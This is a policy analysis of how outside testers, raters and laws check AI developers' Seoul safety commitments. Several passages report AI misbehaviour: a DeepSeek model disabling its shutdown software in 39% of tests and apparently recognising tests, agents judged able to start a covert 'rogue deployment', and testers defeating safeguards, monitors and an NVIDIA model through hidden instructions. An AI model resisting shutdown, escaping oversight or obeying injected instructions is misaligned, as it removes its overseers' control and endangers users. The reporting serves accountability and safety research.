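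The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI's tests covered GLM-5.2's hacking abilities and safeguards, for which Zhipu AI hadn't reported any benchmark results of its own.

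Zhipu AI launched the next version, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, after delaying it by two weeks for more safety testing. According to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. The delay suggests that Zhipu AI took some care, but outsiders don't know what the company tested or changed in those two weeks.

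Anthropic's researchers also tested the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models tested. Anthropic benefits from this comparison because it sells a competing product and had restricted access to its own most capable hacking model. Irregular's findings make the result more believable.

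Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the leading closed models in hacking also differ. NIST estimates about four months, Reuters reported. Barry used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found a longer gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The estimated lag depends heavily on which tests are included.

### The British comparison

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Seoul summit, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. One of these is a company network with about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

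| Model | Short tasks | Simulated company network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6, four months older | Level with Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, five months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

The institute mainly concludes that the two models perform like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That seems to understate how far DeepSeek is behind. In the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when it was new, so V4-Pro must be more than seven months behind the leading models on this test.

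The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long task going. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

Even so, the gap has narrowed. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap gives defenders time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Safeguards barely interfered with the institute's tests, though V4-Pro occasionally refused a task. A full V4-Pro run on the company network would cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

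### Which developers get tested

The American government has since changed CAISI's name to CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and assesses the systems of "adversary" countries.

Government testers don't appear to choose developers based on whether they signed the Seoul commitments. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that hasn't signed, has had at least two official evaluations. CAISI tested its Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated company network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

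None of these official evaluations covers a model from Mistral, Cohere, Naver or the Technology Innovation Institute, although all four have released weights for at least some of their models. The US government doesn't usually consider their home countries adversaries, and their models are rarely the most capable open-weight ones. A government may still have tested their models privately. The British institute's figures for 2025 come from internal evaluations, and its article doesn't name the models tested.

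Independent testers can be just as selective. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, launched a ranking of how well safeguards resist misuse, but tested only four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

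| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 |

The order matches SaferAI's ranking of the same four companies for risk treatment. This is weak evidence that people can learn something about a company's safeguards from its framework, but with only four companies, the match could easily be luck. There is no result for the other 16 Seoul signatories, including Microsoft, which SaferAI scored slightly above Google DeepMind for risk treatment.

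Chinese organisations have also begun to test Chinese models. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with members from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through the company's public service. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that in 39% of tests in which the model was warned of a shutdown, it disabled the software meant to shut it down. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek.

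DeepSeek paid for the outside evaluation in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026). Concordia AI, a research and consulting organisation, designed and ran the tests. It says that DeepSeek couldn't change or veto the findings, and that they agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the outcome. These terms are reasonable, though a paid evaluator may still want to be hired again.

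The Future of Life Institute had found no sign of such tests at DeepSeek when it stopped collecting evidence in June, so the F it gave DeepSeek for risk assessment is partly out of date. But the assessment may have come late. DeepSeek seems to number its models by release date, which would mean this one came out on 13 August, 15 weeks before Concordia AI published the results.

### What a test says about a promise

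Suppose outsiders show that Norvane, the hypothetical signatory, has released the kind of model it promised to withhold, one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Norvane may have run no tests, run poor ones, or seen the danger and released the model anyway. The outsiders would need Norvane's records to know which.

Zhipu AI's case is harder to judge because the company has published no safety framework. GLM-5.2 helped testers build attacks, but Zhipu AI had never published a limit that this could cross. xAI's draft framework, by contrast, included thresholds that outsiders could compare with Grok 4's results. A company that publishes no thresholds openly breaks its Seoul promise, but testers then have no more specific commitment to check.

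A good test result can also mislead. Fangcun found that DeepSeek's model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committee was arguing for an American alternative, but the same problem could affect a model from any country.

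Whether people download a model or use the developer's own service also matters. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as someone who downloaded it would run it, and noted that results from Zhipu AI's service might differ. The service could have good protections that don't apply when people run the model themselves.

### Whom the laws reach

Records of what a company tested and decided would fill some of these gaps, and a few laws now require them. Most of these laws treat the computing power used in training as a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be.

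The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. It must also keep technical documentation for regulators, unless the model is open-source. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train.

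A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters the model uses at once, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. If Norvane's model uses 40 billion parameters at a time and learns from 30 trillion tokens, its training takes about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. An efficient developer could build a very capable model without reaching the threshold, but the European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk for other reasons.

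Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Eleven of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Samsung and Zhipu AI, aren't on the list.

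Meta declined to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice because it thought the code restricted innovation, but companies have the same legal duties whether they sign or not (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing the rules for new models in August 2026, but must wait until August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began (Hill, 2025). It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines.

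California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false statements about whether they are following it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, whereas the Seoul commitments carry no penalty.

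New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets similar duties for large developers, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same subject.

| Law | What the public sees | What only regulators see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Summary of training data | Technical documentation, on request |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk, for those following the code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
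| California's SB 53, large developers | Framework and a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Framework | Incident reports |

Keeping some records from the public is sensible in some respects, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help someone exploit them. But the public can't read the records that reveal most about conduct, such as incident reports. California plans to publish an annual summary without company names, which will help people judge the industry but not any particular company.

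### What six signatories have to file

Mistral signed all three chapters of the EU code, including the one on safety. If it has a model with systemic risk, it should have written a safety framework and given the AI Office a full copy. The code requires it to publish only a summary, and only if needed to manage the risk. So Mistral could have a framework that European officials have read, even though the Future of Life Institute found no published one.

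It is also possible that Mistral has no model above the threshold and so has had nothing to file. Outsiders can't easily check, because Mistral scored zero for disclosing computing power in Stanford's transparency index. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would at least show whether Mistral should have a framework. Mistral is probably below California's revenue threshold for now.

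Amazon and Microsoft also signed the whole code, and both earn far more than $500 million a year. If either has trained a model above California's threshold, the state can sue it for breaking the framework it published voluntarily after Seoul. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade these two companies, but they may soon be easier to hold to their commitments than some of the companies it does grade. The public would see only the framework and the reports on new models, while incident reports would go to the state.

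Cohere also signed the code. Its models are probably too small for the stricter European duties or California's law to apply. If so, the only document about them that it must publish is the summary of training data, and it could weaken or withdraw its safety framework without breaking either law.

Samsung has enough revenue to fall under California's fullest duties, but they would apply only if it trained a model much larger than one that runs on a phone. It hasn't signed the EU code. The EU's basic duties still apply if Samsung puts its own general-purpose models into products it sells in Europe, but the resulting documents cover training data, not severe risks.

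Zhipu AI hasn't signed the code either. The AI Act may still cover a model that people in Europe can download, but if the model is open-source and below the threshold, the Act requires only a copyright policy and a public summary of training data. California's fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI puts Zhipu AI's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, it would pass $500 million in 2028.

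Chinese authorities may know much more about the company. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the state but not to the public. Zhipu AI kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 found, but later removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

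## Which signatories go unobserved, and what that means

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index grades seven of the 20 Seoul signatories, and SaferAI's 2025 study scores 12. Five companies are in both, so the two together cover 14. Neither covers 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung Electronics or the Technology Innovation Institute. Outsiders would notice if one of these six failed to publish the safety framework it promised at Seoul. They might not notice if the framework's content fell short of the promises, and they mostly wouldn't notice if the company's conduct did. But outsiders also know very little about conduct at most of the rated companies.

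### Who checks which companies

The table below shows whether each assessment checks a company's publication, content or conduct. "Reported conduct" is conduct as the company describes it. The two academic studies (Stanford's transparency index and the White House study) rely mostly on reported conduct. Each row groups companies with the same coverage.

| Signatories | METR's tracker | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute | Academic studies | METR's risk report |
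|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | publication | content | content, some conduct | reported conduct | conduct |
| xAI | publication | content | content, some conduct | reported conduct | none |
| Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, NVIDIA | publication | content | none | reported conduct | none |
| G42, Magic, Naver | publication | content | none | none | none |
| Mistral | publication | none | publication, some conduct | reported conduct | none |
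| Zhipu AI | publication | none | publication, some conduct | none | none |
| IBM, Inflection AI | publication | none | none | reported conduct | none |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute | publication | none | none | none | none |

The last column is for METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information such as how the companies themselves use those models.

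The academic studies include IBM and Inflection AI, so only four signatories have no score in any of the last four columns. The Midas Project graded two of them, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, in February 2025. The table leaves out the Midas Project's tracker because METR has a later record of the same companies. METR's tracker is the only one of these assessments that covers the other two, 01.AI and MiniMax.

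SaferAI's count of 12 may be out of date, since the Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. But the update is unlikely to have added any of the six missing companies, because SaferAI scores only published frameworks, and METR still counted 12 of those in June.

New assessments tend to cover the same developers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions an April 2026 risk-management assessment from UC Berkeley, which again included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 tests how models behave as agents and covers a slightly wider range of developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for NVIDIA and Zhipu AI as well as the usual American developers, but mentions none of the six.

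### Whether a missing company can break its promise unseen

A signatory's failure to publish is visible even if nobody grades that company. METR lists every signatory, so anyone can quickly learn that MiniMax and Inflection AI had published nothing by December 2025, though few people may have read about it. Mistral defended itself to a news agency after it came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. Inflection AI, which made the same promise at the same summit, is listed by METR but not graded by anyone.

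The table makes the gap in ratings of framework content look larger than it is. SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks that METR counts. The remaining gaps are mostly the companies' own doing, because the other eight signatories either have no document to score or, like IBM and Samsung, have one that METR doesn't count as a framework for severe risks.

The risk is that nobody will recheck the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. Roughly twice a year, the Future of Life Institute's staff return to the frameworks of the five publishers they cover. For the other seven, a reader has to rely on SaferAI or compare the versions themselves. If Naver deleted a threshold next month, the new text would be on its website, but somebody would need to have kept the old version to notice the change.

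The claim is strongest for conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks as limited so far. It attributes this to how new most frameworks are, how little information is public, and the lack of standardised external audits. These problems affect both graded and ungraded companies.

Some of the Future of Life Institute's evidence, for example, comes from the companies it grades, though a reader who sees a C+ next to Anthropic's name might assume that someone had checked independently. Based on Anthropic's answer to the institute's survey, the grading sheet on the Seoul commitments describes the company's framework as "substantially implemented", meaning that most of its policies and safeguards are in operation. Meta's entry has the same description, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still implementing theirs.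 The institute also says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

METR comes closest to doing that. METR's *Featured Research* lists four pieces of work from 2026 that go well beyond reading published policies:

- In March, METR tried to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents internally.
- In early May, it reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models.
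- Later that month, it published the Frontier Risk Report on four companies.
- In August, it investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in a hacking incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

METR takes no payment for this work, though developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free use of their models. It depends on companies for access, so a company can presumably decline to be studied.

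METR's questions also differ from the one an auditor checking the Seoul commitments would ask. The Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without people knowing. This finding about danger is important, but it doesn't show whether Google followed its framework. No outsider appears to have audited any of the 20 companies against its whole framework.

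Four signatories have had an independent organisation look at unpublished evidence about how they use their models, and 16 have not. A company's conduct goes unobserved mainly because companies control the evidence. Being left out of the ratings is a poor explanation, since three of the 16 (xAI, Mistral and Zhipu AI) have a grade from the Future of Life Institute.

### Cohere at each level

Cohere has a published framework, a score and no grade, which makes it a useful case to follow from one level to the next.

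Cohere published its framework as promised, and METR links to it. SaferAI rated the framework the weakest of the twelve, and readers can look up the passages behind the score. One of Cohere's better results was for having an executive in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues gave it 25% on that criterion, compared with a median of zero, because its framework mentions a similar role without describing it in detail.

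The available evidence doesn't show whether the person in that role has ever delayed a release, or could. Cohere has no grade from the Future of Life Institute, no published government test and no recent transparency score. The White House study counted only what companies had published, so it didn't measure their conduct. If Cohere skipped a test that its framework required, outsiders would probably notice only if it had also promised to publish the results.

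Adding Cohere to the Future of Life Institute's index would help a little, but it wouldn't reveal the skipped test. The institute's staff would look for benchmark results and press reports, and send the company a survey with questions about outside testing. The reviewers couldn't verify Cohere's answers, and if the company didn't reply, they would have a mostly blank sheet like DeepSeek's.

### The case for covering few companies

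Severe harm will probably come first from the most capable models. A company whose best model can't help anyone make a pathogen will automatically keep a promise not to release a dangerous one, so we would learn almost nothing about the company's character by checking. On this view, the Future of Life Institute is right to focus on the leading developers.

Expert time is also scarce. The 2026 index has 37 indicators and covers nine companies, so the panel has 333 entries to consider. Adding the 13 other signatories would raise that to 814. Stelling and colleagues describe their approach as depth over breadth, and they could explain each of their 780 scores partly because they assessed only frameworks.

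If the index were expanded to include 01.AI, the company's grading sheet might be nearly empty, and the reviewers would have to either give it an F for disclosing nothing or leave it ungraded. An F based on missing information would add little to METR's note that 01.AI has no framework.

The first of these arguments has weakened. Leading open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a developer outside the top group could soon release a model with the abilities that worry people today, and a rater that waits until then will have no earlier grade to compare with. The argument about scarce reviewers is better, but an institute could still grade nine companies in full, send the other signatories a two-page questionnaire, and publish who answered.

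### The case for covering every signatory

The companies' promise to follow the Seoul commitments doesn't depend on how well their models do on a leaderboard. A small developer might reply that it has no frontier model, but somebody has to ask it first.

Under the selection rules, a company can also drop out of the Future of Life Institute's index if its models fall behind, and it can stay out of SaferAI's results by never publishing a framework. The institute grades five of the 12 signatories that published a framework but only two of the eight that didn't, so the companies known to have broken the Seoul promise get less attention than those that kept it.

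Leaving signatories unobserved matters because signing was good publicity. When The Midas Project released its tracker, it warned against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" while failing to keep them. Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute got the same credit as Anthropic in May 2024. They have since received far less criticism than Mistral, although all three lack the same document.

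A company left out of safety ratings may also avoid criticism unrelated to its Seoul commitments. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers took control of one of NVIDIA's open models within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time, the worst result reported, by hiding instructions in material the model was processing. This doesn't suggest that NVIDIA broke a Seoul commitment, but it would presumably count against the company in the Future of Life Institute's index, which has never included NVIDIA.

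These arguments are stronger for listing more companies than for grading more of them. Most of the unfairness would disappear if each rater published one line on every signatory it left out, noting whether the company had a framework and whether anyone had asked it for more. Stelling and colleagues already do half of this in a footnote that names six non-publishers.

### How unequal scrutiny distorts a count of breaches

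Uneven coverage can also make the most closely watched companies look like the worst. Suppose 20 companies have each made ten promises, and outsiders could check any of them with enough effort. Reviewers watch ten of the companies closely and barely look at the other ten. Companies in both groups break one promise in five. The reviewers pick promises at random within each group and recognise every breach they find. These invented numbers give the following results, on average.

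| | Closely watched | Barely watched |
|---|---|---|
| Promises made | 100 | 100 |
| Promises broken | 20 | 20 |
| Promises checked | 80 | 10 |
| Breaches recorded | 16 | 2 |
| Breaches per promise checked | 20% | 20% |

The closely watched companies would look eight times worse by recorded breaches, although the two groups behave identically. Counting recorded breaches can even rank the groups in the wrong order. If the barely watched companies broke 40 promises instead of 20, the reviewers would record about four breaches, and the closely watched companies would still look four times worse despite breaking half as many promises.

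Dividing by the number of promises checked corrects this in theory, but ten checks are too few. If the true breach rate were 20%, reviewers would have about a one in ten chance of finding no breaches in the second group and wrongly concluding that there were none. Reviewers also choose which promises to check based on tips and suspicions, so the breach rate among those promises will probably be higher than the overall rate.

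Gaps in coverage may also affect which companies are known to have weakened or dropped their pause pledges. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have done so, but it doesn't review Amazon, Magic or Naver, so their absence from that list is no evidence that they have kept their promises. The four companies named also have the most detailed public records, which makes their reversals the easiest to detect.

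Failure to publish a framework is the main exception. METR looked for a document from all 20 companies, so its count of eight failures, with some doubt about Samsung, doesn't depend on how well known each company is. It allows a fair comparison between Chinese companies and the rest, which nobody could make for the companies' conduct.

### What ratings have done in other industries

If a bad grade makes a company behave better, leaving the company out gives up that improvement, even when the grade would have been based on thin evidence. The best research on this concerns pollution. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that served investors looking for responsible companies. They expected a poor rating to have the greatest effect on firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving.

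It is usually hard to tell whether a rating changed a firm or merely described it, since an agency may choose firms that were about to change anyway. Toffel explains in an earlier version of the study that it avoided this problem by using an expansion of the agency's coverage, which gave some firms their first ratings. The sample was nearly 600 American firms, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch business website. Firms with poor first ratings later improved more than the others.

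Later research found that ratings can also affect unrated firms whose peers are rated. Sharkey and Bromley, in a 2015 article in the *American Sociological Review*, compared firms by how many of their peers had a KLD rating. According to Chicago Booth's summary, *One Way to Tame Polluters*, rated firms cut their toxic emissions more when their peers also had ratings. The pattern varied with the type of rating and often with competition and regulation.

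This is the most encouraging finding for anyone worried about the six missing signatories. MiniMax might publish a framework because Zhipu AI was criticised for not having one, even if nobody ever graded MiniMax. But Zhipu AI would have to respond to the criticism first, and it hasn't published a framework after four editions of the index.

Ratings can also lead companies to disclose information that the law requires only of others. Keeve's *Disclosure Spillovers Through ESG Ratings* examines a 2017 British rule that made firms disclose the gap between men's and women's pay. Firms outside the rule became more likely to disclose this gap voluntarily if their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings were similar to those of the firms it covered. Keeve attributes this to competition for better ratings. If AI works the same way, European and Californian rules might push Zhipu AI to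 publish more, because the Future of Life Institute compares it with companies that must comply. 01.AI wouldn't face that pressure because it has no grade.

A good rating may lead a company to behave less responsibly. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that firms with favourable ratings then performed worse. Anthropic has repeatedly come top of the Future of Life Institute's index and has retreated on its pause pledge. One case can't show that the ratings contributed to this, and competition is a simpler explanation, but raters shouldn't assume that good ratings are harmless.

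There are two reasons to be careful about applying any of this to AI. KLD had customers who traded shares based on its ratings, but it isn't clear that many investors use AI safety grades this way. Emissions data that firms had to report to the government also provided a way to check the effect on pollution, and AI has no equivalent. If a developer's grade goes up, the main evidence that its conduct has improved is often the same disclosures that raised the grade.

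### When silence is bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why a seller who says nothing about quality may be hiding something. Suppose ten companies have safety practices of different quality, one at each level from 1 to 10, and each can prove its level at no cost. If they all stay silent, outsiders will assume each is average, at 5.5. The companies at levels 6 to 10 then gain by proving their level.

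Outsiders now know that the silent companies are at levels 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so the companies at levels 4 and 5 disclose. That lowers the average among the silent companies to 2, which gives the company at level 3 a reason to disclose, and then the company at level 2 does the same. Only the worst company gains nothing by disclosing, so outsiders can treat silence as proof of the lowest quality.

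This argument holds only if the company knows its own quality and outsiders know that it does. Proof must also be easy to provide and impossible to fake. Everyone must agree on what counts as better, and outsiders must notice the company's silence and draw the right conclusion from it.

Most of these assumptions hold for publication. Mistral knows whether it has a framework, and publishing one would prove that it exists. Publishing can't be very difficult, since Magic and Cohere did it. So it is reasonable to infer that in mid-2026 Mistral had no framework that it wanted the public to read, though European officials might have seen one. The assumption that everyone agrees on what is better is less certain, because Mistral seems dismissive of severe risks and might not expect a framework to impress the customers it cares about.

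The argument mostly fails for conduct because companies can't easily prove what they do. If careful and careless companies can both claim to test thoroughly, we learn little from the claim or its absence. Disclosure can also be dangerous, since details of a test for biological weapons could help someone build one. California's ban on materially false statements may help. If lying about a framework can lead to a fine, one large developer's statement becomes more believable and another's silence more suspicious.

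Before we count a company's silence against it, we also have to know that it had a chance to respond. Mistral chose not to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. MiniMax isn't in the institute's index and had no reason to receive the survey, so its missing grade reflects the institute's choice and we can't fairly hold it against the company. We can fairly hold the missing framework against MiniMax, because it promised to publish one.

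### Whether ratings have changed AI developers

The clearest effect of ratings so far is on disclosure, since some companies published new information for Stanford's transparency index. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score rose from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. These changes don't prove whether rating works, because the researchers changed the criteria and which companies they scored, and many companies stopped cooperating.

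The Future of Life Institute's scores changed less. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) graded seven companies, and six of them scored higher a year later. Zhipu AI, for instance, rose from 0.62 to 0.88. But the average for the seven rose only from about 1.40 to 1.47, too small a change to attribute to anything when the panel and the indicators also changed. The seventh company, xAI, fell from 1.23 to 0.65. It had answered the institute's previous survey but ignored the one in 2026, so being graded repeatedly doesn't always make a company more open.

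Better frameworks aren't strong evidence either, because the law is changing at the same time. In its new framework, Meta promises to publish a description of how each of its frontier models should behave. The institute has an indicator for this, so Meta may have been responding to its grade. But the EU's code of practice calls for a similar description, and the legal duties behind the code apply to Meta too. The institute notes that several companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Similarly, xAI published its first framework after SaferAI gave it a zero, but also after the Seoul deadline.

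Zhipu AI is a more direct test because it has been in every edition. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025), the company said it was developing a plan for existential risk. The index may have prompted that promise, but by the following June the company still had no published safety framework, and it got an F for existential safety.

The most promising example is a review rather than a rating. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models that automate research and development, and later updated its review. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the update. METR had a specific argument to examine and a company willing to discuss it. A letter grade gives a company much less to work with, although SaferAI's suggestions for improving each score come closer to what METR's review offered.

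Mistral's first grade from the institute, in July 2026, could provide better evidence. It resembles the change that Chatterji and Toffel used, since Mistral had no framework and got a bad grade, while 01.AI and MiniMax remained ungraded. If Mistral publishes a framework in the next year and the other two don't, the grade may have helped, although Mistral is also the only one of the three that has signed the EU's code. If all three publish one, the cause is probably something else, unless Mistral's bad grade also worried the other two.
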